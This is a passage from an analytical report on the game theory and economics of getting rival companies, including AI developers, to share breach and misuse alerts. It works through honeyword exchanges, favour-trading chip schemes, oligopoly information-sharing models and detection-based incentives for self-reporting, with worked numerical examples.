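Together, the three tests are good evidence that the incentive exists if sites behave as the model assumes, but they can't show that companies would join. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* describes honeywords as "theoretically powerful but unused", so most companies would have to adopt these decoy passwords before they had anything for others to monitor. Nanda and Reiter hope that the exchange would make honeywords worth adopting. But an early adopter would have few partners, and the simulations begin with everyone already taking part.

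The US National Science Foundation is giving Reiter's project on intrusion detection about $600,000 from June 2025 to May 2029. Its aims include finding ways to motivate organisations to join data exchanges and ways to choose which partners to query.

The simulations also assume honest monitoring rather than test it. Their free-riders are sites that openly offer little, so none of the reported losses account for a site that offers a lot and then ignores the requests.

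The simulations also stop once a site has had its chance to detect a breach. Under the bidding rule, the site would receive the same future slots whether or not it told anyone about the breach. A lower risk in these tests therefore means that more companies would discover their own breaches. That discovery is necessary for self-reporting but gives companies no reason to do it.

An older design, *GUIDEX* (Zhu, Fung and colleagues, 2012), deals directly with dishonest helpers. It proposed a network in which an organisation's intrusion detection system, the software that looks for signs of a break-in, could query its partners' systems, for example when it couldn't classify a suspicious file. Each organisation had a limited capacity to answer and gave more help to partners that had helped it more, as in the password scheme, but it also weighted each partner's help by how much it trusted that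 partner.

That trust came partly from test consultations. An organisation would send a partner a request whose answer it already knew, disguised as a real one. A partner that answered carelessly or dishonestly would lose the sender's trust, and then its help. The bookshop could run a similar test by entering a wrong password on a watched account at the travel site and checking whether a reply came back. As long as the travel site can't tell tests from real logins, it has to answer all of them to be safe.

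Zhu and colleagues simulated a network of three members that could each answer 20 requests a day. When they set the members' trust values at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the most trusted member received the most help. When all three were fully trusted and one member's capacity varied from 3 to 30, the help it received rose roughly in proportion to what it gave. This rewards contributing much more strongly than the mild rule in the password scheme does. They also proved that members had no reason to exaggerate how much help they needed, because partners would first help those that were easier to satisfy.

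However, Zhu and colleagues built the willingness to help into their model. Each member tries to satisfy its partners, especially the trustworthy and generous ones, a motive they call altruistic. Their results show that such members would settle into a stable pattern of exchange, but a company that cared only about its own security might behave differently. They also measured how much help members received, whereas Nanda and Reiter estimated how much damage the help prevented. The password study is stronger on both motives and outcomes, although it has no equivalent of GUIDEX's trust scores.

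Organisations could also pay for alerts. Alexopoulos, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues (2019) designed *TRIDEnT*, a market where organisations that might be competitors can trade alerts. A seller advertises a live stream from its own detection systems, with a price and a description of the network and the type of detector, and can choose whom to sell to. Buyers put down a deposit, which encourages them to rate the stream afterwards, and the ratings go on a public ledger. Alexopoulos and colleagues built a working prototype on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, and expected its fees to be negligible.

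A buyer in this market can pay a seller that needs nothing from it, which isn't possible in a barter. The market is also based on a more realistic view of companies than GUIDEX is. Alexopoulos and colleagues modelled two selfish defenders who share information only if doing so reduces their own expected costs, which include the cost of sharing. They identified a pattern of attacks that leads the two to share and proved that this pattern recurs infinitely often. Over unlimited time, even something that happens once a century recurs infinitely often, so although the proof rules out permanent silence, it doesn't establish that competitors would share often enough to stop an attack.

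The market comes closer than the password scheme to rewarding a company for revealing its own trouble, because a seller earns money from evidence of attacks on its own network. But the seller decides which alerts to sell, and buyers can rate only the alerts they receive. A company could earn an excellent rating by selling thousands of alerts about failed attacks while withholding evidence of a successful one.

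## The theory of trading favours when favours are hard to see

Economists have studied withheld help using a simple model. Two parties each get occasional chances to do the other a favour, and only the party with the chance knows about it. Möbius introduced the model in 2001, and later work has established how much self-interested parties can gain from exchanging favours.

In the model in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, 2013), at most one of two parties gets a chance to help the other in each period, and the recipient gains more from help than the giver loses. Suppose the parties are two AI developers, A and B, that sometimes find evidence that the other has been breached. Each month there is a 10% chance that A finds evidence about B, a 10% chance that B finds evidence about A, and an 80% chance that neither finds any. An alert brings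 the recipient a gain of 5 and the sender a loss of 2. If both sent every alert, each would on average gain 0.5 a month from alerts received and lose 0.2 from alerts sent, for a net gain of 0.3.

### Why "I had nothing to report" is a safe excuse

When B hears nothing from A, it can't tell whether A found nothing or kept quiet. Even if A is honest, B will hear nothing in nine months out of ten. If the companies simply promised to send every alert, either could save 2 by breaking the promise without the other finding out, so the promise would be worthless.

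They could instead agree to suspend cooperation for a while after any month in which neither sends an alert. Each would then have a reason to send alerts, but they would also punish themselves for months when there was nothing to report. By Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell's formula, this joint punishment can support the exchange in the example only if each company finds something in more than two months out of seven. Months with nothing to report would then make up less than 43% of the total, compared with 80% in the example.

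When quiet months are very rare, joint punishment can work better than trading favours, because the companies seldom have to carry out the threat. The amount of monitoring therefore matters even before anyone keeps count of favours, because companies that monitor more also find more, which makes a long silence less plausible.

### One chip

Chips give companies a reason to share alerts even when nobody can detect that they are withholding them. A chip is a unit of credit that a company earns by doing a favour and spends to receive one. The simplest scheme has two companies and one chip. The company that holds the chip is the creditor and the other is the debtor. When the debtor sends an alert, it receives the chip and the two swap roles. The creditor sends no alerts, because the debtor has no chip to give in return. A debtor that hides what it has found won't be caught, but it remains the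 debtor and still receives no alerts.

Let C be the total value of being the creditor from now on, D the value of being the debtor, and δ the discount factor. Then:

**D = 0.1 × (−2 + δC) + 0.9 × δD**

**C = 0.1 × (5 + δD) + 0.9 × δC**

The debtor has a 10% chance of finding something, in which case it loses 2 and becomes the creditor next month. The creditor has a 10% chance of receiving an alert worth 5 and becoming the debtor. Subtracting the debtor's equation from the creditor's gives C − D = 0.7 / (1 − 0.8δ).

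A debtor that has found something will send the alert if becoming the creditor next month is worth at least the cost today, so δ(C − D) must be at least 2. This simplifies to 2.3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.87. In general, if p is each side's chance of finding something, the condition is:

**δ ≥ cost / (cost + p × (benefit − cost))**

Only the debtor sends alerts, and both companies are equally likely to find something, so half of all possible favours happen. If the companies could see each other's opportunities, they could agree to send every alert and stop for good after the first refusal. A company that refused would save 2 but lose a net gain of 0.3 a month from the next month on, so it would not benefit from refusing if δ were at least 0.87, the same threshold as in the one-chip case. At this level of patience, the companies therefore exchange half as many favours as they could if they saw each other's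 opportunities.

The unused half is troubling when the favours are security warnings. A creditor that finds evidence of a break-in at the debtor doesn't share it, and the debtor's customers may be harmed as a result. Sending urgent warnings anyway would protect those customers but give the debtor less reason to earn the chip.

In the model, the chance of finding something is fixed, but a real company can raise it by monitoring more. With δ at 0.95, an opportunity is worth about 0.77 to the debtor after subtracting what it loses by sending the alert. Extra monitoring that doubled the debtor's chance of finding something that month would therefore be worth about 0.08 to it. The creditor would gain nothing from monitoring more, since it has no use for what it might find. A one-chip scheme thus gives only one company at a time a reason to monitor.

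### More chips require more patience

With more chips, a company can do several favours in a row before it has to wait for one in return. If there are K chips in total, A holds between 0 and K of them, gaining one when it sends an alert and losing one when B does. Olszewski and Safronov (2018), in *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors*, show that when the two sides are equally likely to have an opportunity to do a favour, A is equally likely to hold any number of chips from 0 to K in the long run. A withholds its alerts only when it holds every chip, which is 1/(K + 1) of the time. The same applies to B, so K/(K + 1) of all possible favours happen.

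The thresholds below come from applying the one-chip reasoning to the same example with more chips. The last column shows the monthly discount factor as an annual figure.

| Chips in total | Share of favours that happen | Lowest monthly discount factor | What a gain a year away must be worth, relative to the same gain today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.870 | 19% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.958 | 60% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.979 | 78% |
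| 4 | 80% | 0.988 | 86% |
| 9 | 90% | 0.997 | 97% |

Companies need more patience when there are more chips, because each extra chip is worth less to a company that already has many. A company with eight of the nine chips is in little danger of running out. If it pays 2 to earn the ninth, it may wait years before it benefits, so it is tempted to say it found nothing.

*The Chip Strategies Approximately Achieve Efficiency at the Optimal Rate* (Kawahara, 2019) shows that, with the best number of chips, the loss shrinks in proportion to the square root of 1 − δ as the parties become more patient. Halving the loss therefore requires 1 − δ to fall to about a quarter of its previous value. In the table, going from 80% of favours to 90% requires 1 − δ to fall from about 0.012 to 0.003. The paper also proves that no other scheme improves on this rate, although a more elaborate scheme can still do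 better at a given level of patience.

A company's discount factor depends on how much it values future profits, and it falls if the exchange might end. If A thinks there is a 5% chance each month that the exchange will collapse, its discount factor can't exceed 0.95, and only the one-chip scheme will work. This is a serious obstacle in an industry where companies can overtake one another in months and partners may fall out.

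More frequent opportunities to do favours can make up for some impatience. If A and B each found something in 30% of months instead of 10%, the minimum discount factor for using three chips would fall from 0.979 to 0.940. Companies with a discount factor of 0.95 could then use three chips and exchange three quarters of the possible favours, of which there would be many more. More monitoring can therefore support more sharing, but only if both companies do it. If only one company searches harder, it will mostly find more evidence than its partner can repay.

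Smaller favours might help impatient companies too, though not in the example above. If A sends half an alert at half the cost and B gets half the benefit, the threshold stays at 0.87. *Favor-trading with Concave Utility Functions* (Kalla, 2010) shows that when the first part of a favour brings the recipient the most benefit relative to its cost, two parties can always sustain some exchange if the favours are small enough, however impatient they are. Some warnings may fit this pattern. An attacker's network address is little burden to share and may be the most useful part of an alert, while explaining how the sender detected the attacker is a much greater burden.

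### Debts that shrink

When every favour is worth exactly one chip, a company earns a full chip for each favour until it holds them all, then earns nothing for the next one. In *Trading Favors*, Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008) let the reward vary with the balance, so that a party with more credit earns less for each further favour. They also let credit fade during periods when neither party does a favour, which they call forgiveness. They found that these two changes allow considerably higher payoffs than one-for-one chips.

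Forgiveness puts pressure on the creditor to share. A creditor whose claim never fades can keep its findings to itself and wait for repayment. If its claim shrinks after every quiet month, it loses something by staying silent, so it has a reason to send at least part of what it finds. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell derived a similar scheme.

In this scheme, a company can do part of a favour. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the numbers used above, a company that has just received an alert owes a full favour if it finds something the next month. The company that sent the alert, now the creditor, also has to share what it finds, but owes only about 4% of a favour. After a year in which neither sends anything, the debtor owes about 69% of a favour and the creditor about 36%. A favour of any size then restores the original gap, and the company that did it is the creditor.

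The improvement is small in this example. Shrinking debts raise the share of possible favours that are done from 50% to 52%, and even an extremely patient pair would reach no more than about 53%. Two ordinary chips give 67% once the discount factor reaches 0.958. Hauser and Hopenhayn found larger gains because they allowed a wider choice of schemes, whereas Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell's result applies to schemes that keep the two parties' combined future payoff constant.

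A group of companies would also have to agree on how fast debts shrink and how the amount owed for a favour changes, and then keep accurate accounts. Simple chips would be easier to explain to the lawyers and managers who must approve the exchange. Kawahara's result suggests that patient companies would lose fairly little by choosing simple chips.

### Companies of different sizes

Olszewski and Safronov proved that a simple system of chips can bring two parties as close as they like to full cooperation if both are patient enough and there are enough chips. The result requires that the two be in symmetric positions and that each have only two possible states in any period, such as having an opportunity to do a favour or not.

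Suppose A is larger and finds something about B in 20% of months, while B still finds something about A in 10%. In the long run, A can't earn more chips than it spends, so it can do only as many favours as B does. At most two thirds of possible favours happen, however many chips there are. Olszewski and Safronov proved the general point with a game in which two players repeatedly decide who gets an apple. If one player values the apple more in over half of the periods, simple chips fall short of full efficiency by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero, however patient the players are.

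They fix this by awarding some chips at random. A would receive a chip for only half of its favours, chosen by a draw that both companies can see. On average, it would do two favours, costing 4 in total, for each favour worth 5 that it received, so it would still gain. If A had three times as many opportunities as B, it would have to do three favours, costing 6, for each one it received, and it would refuse. With these costs and benefits, no barter can get every favour done once one company has more than two and a half times as many opportunities as the other. A large developer and a small one could still trade some favours, but the large one would withhold much of what it found unless it had another reason to help.

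Favours of different sizes cause a further problem. Evidence that someone has stolen a competitor's model is far more valuable than the name of one abusive account, and a company may lose more by sharing it. If each alert earned one chip, companies would send the alerts they lose least by sharing and claim to have found nothing more. Olszewski and Safronov show that when each party has more than two possible states, even random chips may not come close to full efficiency. They have designed a more complicated chip scheme that does come close for two parties with any number of states, but again only if both are very patient.

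Companies can also leave a voluntary exchange. Caro Burnett and Carrasco, in *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking*, study a related problem in which two parties repeatedly make a joint decision without payments, and each privately knows which action it prefers. If either can leave after seeing how things stand, the outcome is always inefficient, however patient the parties are. An AI developer that owed its rivals many favours could likewise leave, so the others would have to keep what it owed small enough that it preferred to stay.

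### Favours that both sides can recognise

In the chip models, a company can't see when the other has an opportunity to do a favour. The models assume that both companies know when a favour has been done, and they then move the chip. That assumption is realistic when one neighbour minds another's children, but less so for a security alert. B might say that it already knew about the break-in, or that the evidence was useless, and refuse to hand over the chip. A might send worthless alerts to earn chips. A rule could award a chip whenever B bans an account that A has named, but B decides which accounts to ban, so it could still withhold the chip.

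*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) considers companies that can judge each other's disclosures only imperfectly. Cooperation is easier to sustain if they all see the same assessment, such as a rating from a common source, because they can agree on when a company has broken the rules. If each company has only its own impression, sufficiently patient companies can still cooperate by telling each other what they observed. Members of an alert exchange therefore have good reason to report regularly on the alerts they receive.

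Monitoring is even harder to recognise than an alert, and a monitor earns no chips for a search that finds nothing. The password scheme addresses this by applying proportional response to monitoring slots. AI developers would need something similar, such as planted evidence that an honest monitor should find.

The cost of a favour can also be hidden. *Favor exchange with private costs* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2025) reports a laboratory test of a game in which each player can always help, but only the helper knows whether the cost is high or low.

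### More than two companies

Two companies can barter only if each sometimes has evidence that the other needs. A larger group can use a common currency, known as scrip. If A helps B, B helps C and C helps A, all three benefit even though no pair could have bartered. *Blind Dynamic Resource Allocation in Closed Networks via Mirror Backpressure* (2019) gives the example of the Capitol Hill Babysitting Co-op, in which couples paid one another in scrip for babysitting. It also cites a proposal for kidney exchange under which hospitals would earn points by submitting donor-patient pairs to a central exchange and lose points by carrying out transplants.

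The group has to decide how much scrip to issue. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) found that members benefit most when the amount of scrip per member is just below the level that causes a "monetary crash", in which scrip loses so much value that nobody will work to earn it. If there is too little scrip, members who need help can't pay for it. The right amount would be especially hard to set in an exchange of security alerts, because members wouldn't know in advance how many break-ins there would be to report.

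The developers would also need a rule for a member that runs out of favours to call in. Refusing to warn it leaves its customers exposed, but warning it on credit gives it less reason to monitor for the others.

Some alerts help many companies at once. Olszewski and Safronov point out that it is then unclear who should hand over a chip, or what fraction of one. If one company warned 29 others and each gave it a full chip, a single alert could use up the group's supply. If the 29 gave one chip between them, the sender would receive no more than it would for warning one company.

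A group can trade favours without a common currency. According to Kawahara, Möbius showed that one-chip arrangements between pairs can sustain cooperation on a network whose members rarely deal with one another. But when companies can choose among several partners, they may not choose the ones that need them most. Çelebi (2024), in *Substitutability in Favor Exchange*, found that when members of such a network differ, they tend to trade with others like themselves, and inequality gets worse. Without a rule like Nanda and Reiter's, large AI developers might trade alerts with one another and leave small developers out.

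## The theory of sharing security information with a rival

The chip models treat the cost and benefit of a favour as fixed. Between competitors, both depend on how the companies compete, because a company that learns something from a rival may change its prices, output or security spending. Economists began to study this in the 1980s by modelling trade associations, which collect data on demand and costs from their members and circulate it. These models leave out much of what makes a breach hard to report, such as the risk of a lawsuit, but they explain why rivals exchange some kinds of information and withhold others. The models of security information build on them.

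### What a company gains when its rival knows more

*Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) models companies that each get a private hint about how strong demand will be. Each company decides how much of its hint to reveal, if any, and then chooses how much to produce. In the only Nash equilibrium, where no company can gain by changing its own choices alone, the companies share nothing. A company that expects strong demand would like to expand while its rivals don't, and it would lose that advantage by telling them.

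Whether companies gain by sharing information with rivals depends on the kind of information and the kind of competition. Gal-Or (1986) found that companies competing on output share information about their own production costs. Vives and others found that companies competing on price also gain by sharing what they know about demand. Raith (1996) built a general model that includes nearly all the earlier ones as special cases.

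Currarini and Feri's survey *Information sharing in oligopoly* explains the two effects that matter in Raith's model. Helping a rival understand your business raises your expected profit, because the rival adjusts to you. If you compete on price, helping the rival understand its own business also raises your profit, but if you compete on output, it lowers your profit.

| What the information is about | Companies compete on output | Companies compete on price |
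|---|---|---|
| Demand that they all face | Conceal | Disclose |
| Each company's own, unrelated costs | Disclose | Disclose |

The table covers companies that disclose without asking for anything back. Currarini and Feri also describe an exchange in which a company that reveals nothing receives nothing. This can make sharing worthwhile even in the "conceal" case, if the products are different enough. On a scale from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones, pooling demand information is better for everyone than no sharing if the products score below 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of companies. This limit falls from 0.67 for two companies to 0.29 for six, so requiring something in return helps less as more close competitors join.

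Small groups can share information even when industry-wide sharing fails. Currarini and Feri found that two companies may gain by sharing only with each other, even when all companies sell identical products. If the companies' information tends to contain the same errors, the pair learns something about what outsiders believe, while the outsiders learn nothing in return. Two AI developers might likewise prefer a private arrangement to an industry-wide one.

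Taken literally, the table seems to give the wrong prediction for security information. A new attack method that threatens every developer resembles information about shared demand, and a developer's own break-in resembles information about its own costs, so the table implies that companies competing on output would rather reveal their own break-ins than a common threat. One reason to doubt this is that most of these models have companies commit to a policy before they know whether their news will be good or bad, whereas a developer that decides after a break-in has only bad news to share.

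Some models let companies decide whether to share information after they have seen it. If companies can prove what they say, those with low costs reveal them, rivals infer that companies that stay silent have high costs, and eventually every company reveals its costs. But this can fail when a company might not know its own costs. Break-ins are a clear case of the same problem, because a company can't prove that it hasn't had one and may not know whether it has.

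### Agreeing to share and then lying

Most of the early models allow a company to keep quiet but not to lie. In 1993, Ziv allowed lying and found that companies able to mislead each other always will. Goltsman and Pavlov explain the problem with a small example in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (2014). Two companies make the same product, and the price is 3 minus their total output. Each company's cost per unit is either 0 or 2, and only that company knows which. Neither can produce more than a fixed capacity.

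Suppose the capacity is 0.8 units and both companies have high costs. If both say so, each produces a third of a unit and earns 0.11. If one falsely claims to have low costs, the other expects it to produce at full capacity and cuts its own output to 0.1. The liar can then produce 0.45 and earn 0.20. Every high-cost company would be tempted to lie in this way, so nobody would believe a claim of low costs. Both would do better on average if they could bind themselves to tell the truth.

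For an AI developer, the equivalent lie is to say that it had no break-ins. Ziv's remedy was a charge on each claim, which was higher for companies that claimed lower costs. The charges can go to the other members, so the group doesn't lose the money, but they sometimes exceed the benefit of sharing. A similar charge on AI developers would be highest for a company that reported no break-ins. It could separate honest claims from false ones only if a clean record were worth more to secure companies than to breached ones, and the opposite may be true.

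Goltsman and Pavlov found another remedy that needs no payments. The companies report their costs privately to a trusted mediator, who makes an announcement only if both report high costs. A high-cost company that claims to have low costs still makes its rival produce less, but it no longer learns what the rival will do. In the example above, telling the truth is better if there is at least a 75% chance that the rival has low costs. The method works because a high-cost company needs to know its rival's plans, while a low-cost company produces at full capacity regardless.

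A clearing house for AI developers could use the same principle by giving details of other members' break-ins only to members that report their own. Those details are probably most useful to a developer dealing with an intruder, so the reward would be greatest for the members with something to report. But the details would have to be worth more to them than avoiding the lawsuits and lost customers that a report might bring. Withholding warnings from members that don't report would also have the same drawback as in the chip schemes.

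Members might want to write penalties for lying into a contract instead. Ziv pointed out that such contracts could break competition law. The legal paper *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that sharing incident reports may be unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, but that legal uncertainty alone can deter companies.

### Whether a rival's information replaces a company's own security spending

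Security information differs from data about demand because somebody has to pay to produce it. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003) models two companies that each choose how much to spend on security. Each company also shares some fraction of what it learns, which lowers the other's chance of a breach.

In their simplest case, a partner's information is a perfect substitute for a company's own spending. Suppose each company would spend 100 on its own, and each shares half of what it learns. Each then spends about 67 and gets another 33 worth of protection from its partner, so both are as safe as before at two thirds of the cost.

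But each company can do better by breaking the agreement. If A stops sharing, B must spend 100 again. B still shares half of what it learns, so A gets 50 worth of protection from B and needs to spend only 50 itself. Gordon and colleagues proved that if each company chooses how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. This is because when a company shares more, its partner spends less and so has less to share in return.

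This free-riding occurs even though the model includes no bad press for a company that shares, and neither company profits when the other has a breach. Gordon and colleagues left those factors out to concentrate on subtler barriers. Adding them would make sharing harder.

Sharing can also make companies less safe. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a company cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 when it starts to receive information, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company is still better off, because the saving exceeds the extra expected loss. In another example, sharing makes breaches less likely. Whether the risk rises or falls depends on how much additional spending would reduce it once the company has its partner's information.

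To stop the free-riding, Gordon and colleagues suggested that an industry body charge each member for the other members' losses and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those members would expect if everyone cooperated. Each member would then want to prevent the others' breaches as much as its own. However, the body would have to verify every loss, and companies conceal their losses. The scheme doesn't reward them for reporting one.

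Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, two companies that sell competing products first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. When one company shares or invests more, the other responds by doing more of both.

Two assumptions produce this result. The first is that information from a partner makes further investment cheaper, whereas in the model by Gordon and colleagues it makes further spending less useful. The second is that sharing increases demand, because customers trust a company more when they know a competitor is helping it with security.

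A company can gain by sharing security information that increases demand for its rival's product, because the rival then raises its price and the company can charge more too. This matters most when customers switch easily between products, so Gal-Or and Ghose predict more sharing in more competitive industries. They also predict more sharing by larger companies. Part of the gain comes from customers paying higher prices, so a competition authority might object.

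In this model too, sharing can hurt a company, because customers may leave if its breaches leak out. The companies therefore share only part of what they know. They share anything at all because of an explicit assumption that, when nobody is sharing yet, the first piece of information raises demand more than the leaks reduce it. If sharing reduced a rival's demand instead, neither company would share anything in the symmetric equilibrium.

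For AI developers, that assumption seems more reasonable for warnings about misuse than for self-reports. Customers might trust all the large developers more if they knew the companies warned each other about criminals. One developer's admission of a break-in is less likely to increase their trust in the others, and they won't react to a confidential exchange they don't know about. Stock market studies have found that companies lose value when they announce breaches. The model by Gordon and colleagues therefore seems a safer guide to self-reports, even though it leaves out their most obvious cost.

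### Compulsory sharing and credit for accurate warnings

A law could require companies to share what they find, but it would be harder to make them keep looking. *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing regime* (Barreto, Reinert and colleagues, 2023) models two insurers that are unsure how much cyberattacks will cost them. Each can pay to improve its data. In some situations, both would do so if they could keep the data to themselves, but at most one would if the law made them share. Similarly, an AI developer that had to give competitors every sign of misuse it found could look for fewer.

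Voluntary groups may lack the members with the most to offer. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (2023) models a treaty whose members share data only with one another. In the model, a company always wants to join a group that has more data than the company has. In equilibrium, if one company joins, so does every company with less data, but the largest may stay out. The model is about data in general, but the same could happen with misuse signals, because the developer with the most users probably sees the most abuse.

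In other models, companies have a reason to continue sharing once they have started. In *A Coupling Approach to Analyzing Games with Dynamic Environments* (2022), companies pay a fixed cost to exchange threat information, and they get better at sharing and using it with experience. The survey *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) counted 12 studies of this kind of exchange. The studies began with pairs of companies, moved to larger groups with a trusted third party, and then to networks without one.

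*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) proposes a way to reward companies for honest warnings. The main example is banks that share customers and each see part of a money-laundering operation. A bank that reports strong suspicions may trigger costly investigations and reveal its methods to competitors, so it has a reason to understate the risk.

Under the scheme, each bank reports how likely a transaction is to be illicit. Once it is known whether the transaction was illicit, the bank earns credit for its accuracy, with more credit for earlier warnings. The credit might bring lower regulatory penalties or better access to shared intelligence. The score for each report is 1 minus the square of its error. If a bank believes there is a 70% chance that a transaction is illicit, reporting 70% scores 0.79 on average, while reporting 56% scores 0.77. The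 honest report has the highest average score. The rule has to score reports on legitimate transactions as well as illicit ones, because otherwise banks would score best by calling everything suspicious.

Ni and colleagues tested the effect of honesty using 1.4 million artificial transactions in seven markets. They imposed the understatement themselves, so the test measures the harm it does, not how often banks would understate.

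| How the banks report | Illicit transactions missed | Legitimate transactions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 21.9% | 2.8% |
| They share but understate the risk | 19.8% | 4.1% |
| They share honestly | 10.4% | 5.7% |

In a separate simulation that included competition between the banks, working alone achieved 54% of the best possible benefit to society. Compulsory sharing without rewards for accuracy raised this to only 56%, while the credit scheme raised it to 87%. When competition was intense enough, voluntary sharing without the right incentives was worse than no sharing, because the banks relied on distorted reports and still had to pay for investigations.

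Ni and colleagues argue that the same method would work for cyber threat intelligence. It suits misuse signals fairly well, because several developers may see the same abuser and one of them may later confirm what the abuser was doing. Ni and colleagues also found that, under their assumptions, a company's contribution depends on how much its activity overlaps with other companies' activity, not on its size. The password scheme also depends on shared users.

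Two of the conditions are difficult for AI developers to meet. First, no member's reports can have much influence on the group's overall conclusions, or a company could reduce its own investigations by understating the risk. This condition may be reasonable for dozens of banks but not for five or six large developers. Second, the truth must come out independently of what the company reports. The truth about a concealed break-in may never come out, so the company's report could not be scored.

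Models of AI developers published in 2025 and 2026 mostly cover decisions other than whether to share security information. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares AI safety with information security but studies how much companies spend on safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two developers choose how fast to advance, knowing that a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that each developer considers only its own share of the common danger while keeping the full benefit of moving faster.

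A shared danger gives developers a reason to warn each other. Suppose a developer would lose 2 by sending an alert, but without the alert there is a 1% chance of a disaster in which it would lose 300. Silence then has an expected loss of 3, so the developer should send the alert even if it gets nothing back. The shared danger gives developers less reason to report their own problems, which they can often fix without telling anyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could devastate the whole industry, but that free-riding would still occur. It concludes that the companies need some way to police each other or share information.

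### Self-reporting depends on being watched

In *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) study companies that conceal their own breaches. Any number of companies can join the agreement, and each either discloses everything or conceals something. They face a prisoner's dilemma, the same dilemma facing the two silent developers in the opening example, but with many players. Naghizadeh and Liu hold security spending fixed. This removes the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues studied, so the companies decide only whether to disclose.

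In the simplest case, a company gains a fixed amount from each other company that discloses and loses a fixed amount by disclosing its own information. In an example with invented numbers, each of five companies gains 2 from every other company that discloses and loses 5 by disclosing.

| Number of others that disclose | Payoff from disclosing | Payoff from concealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 |
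| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

In the table, a company's payoff is always 5 higher if it conceals, so if the companies meet only once, nobody discloses. Three companies that disclosed to one another would each lose 1, so at least four must disclose for each to do better than if all concealed.

Now suppose the companies meet repeatedly and, as in the two-developer example, all stop disclosing for good once anyone catches a member concealing. Honest disclosure is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A company that conceals gets 8 now. If q is the detection probability, it has a 1 − q chance of getting away with it and returning to the honest payoff. Disclosure is therefore at least as good when:

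**3/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + δ(1 − q) × 3/(1 − δ)**

This simplifies to δ ≥ 5/(5 + 3q). It has the same form as the single-chip condition, except that the chance of being caught replaces the chance of finding a favour to do.

| Chance that someone detects concealment | Lowest discount factor at which companies disclose |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.625 |
| 50% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.97 |

If nobody can detect concealment, the required discount factor is 1, so no company with any impatience will disclose. The benefits of sharing are the same in every row, so a company's willingness to report its own breaches depends on how well others monitor it.

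The calculation assumes that nobody ever accuses an honest company. If each company instead has a 1% chance per period of being falsely accused, and the chance of detecting real concealment stays at 20%, the required discount factor rises from 0.89 to 0.94. Even if all five companies are always honest, a false accusation will end the agreement after about 20 periods on average. Permanent punishment would therefore be a poor rule for companies whose evidence about each other is uncertain, although it is simple to analyse.

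A shared rating of each company's honesty works better. In Naghizadeh and Liu's model, an outside body, such as a government agency or a research group, provides this rating. It can mistake an honest company for a dishonest one, or the reverse, but it has to be accurate enough to show, over time, which company is probably concealing something. Companies that are patient enough can then come close to full disclosure.

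In an example with two companies, if the rating casts doubt on only one, that company loses some future benefits, for instance by having to disclose for a while without receiving anything, and the other gains the same amount. In the symmetric version, nothing changes if the rating clears both companies or casts doubt on both. The two companies together therefore lose nothing when the rating is wrong.

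The amount that changes hands depends on the quality of the rating. If disclosure costs L, a concealer gets a bad rating with probability α and an honest company gets one with probability ε, their solution simplifies to:

**future benefits transferred = L / (α − ε)**

With a disclosure cost of 5, a rating that catches 90% of concealers and wrongly flags 5% of honest companies requires a transfer of about 5.9. If it catches only 20%, the transfer rises to about 33, and a company facing a penalty that large might prefer to leave the agreement. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that the rating catches concealers more than half the time, so their model doesn't cover the 20% case. The formula still works whenever concealers are more likely than honest companies to get a bad rating, but the penalties needed when detection is weak are much less realistic.

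Without a public rating, each company has only its own suspicions. In *Inter-Temporal Incentives in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016), Naghizadeh and Liu explain why simple threats of punishment may then fail. If A expects B to be honest, A will tend to treat a sign of dishonesty as a mistake. A also knows that B can't see the sign and will carry on cooperating, so A has little reason to start a punishment. Earlier work had shown that such threats can't sustain full disclosure even when the private signs are very informative.

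Companies can get round this by telling one another what they observed. The rules base punishments on these announcements, but a company's own announcement never affects its own payoff. For example, A's statement about B can affect B's future benefits but not A's. This requires at least three companies, so that someone else can judge each one. It leaves A with no reason to lie, but also no positive reason to tell the truth, unless companies tend to see the same signs and the rules use each company's statements to check the others'. Indifference is a weak safeguard among competitors, since A might want to see B punished for reasons that the model leaves out.

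*Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (2025) gives a simple formula for the share of a company's failures that become known through compulsory disclosure or outside detection. If the law forces companies to disclose 40% of security incidents and outsiders find 20% of the rest, 52% become known. Detection adds less as the law exposes more incidents, so it adds the most where reporting is voluntary, as it usually is between competitors.

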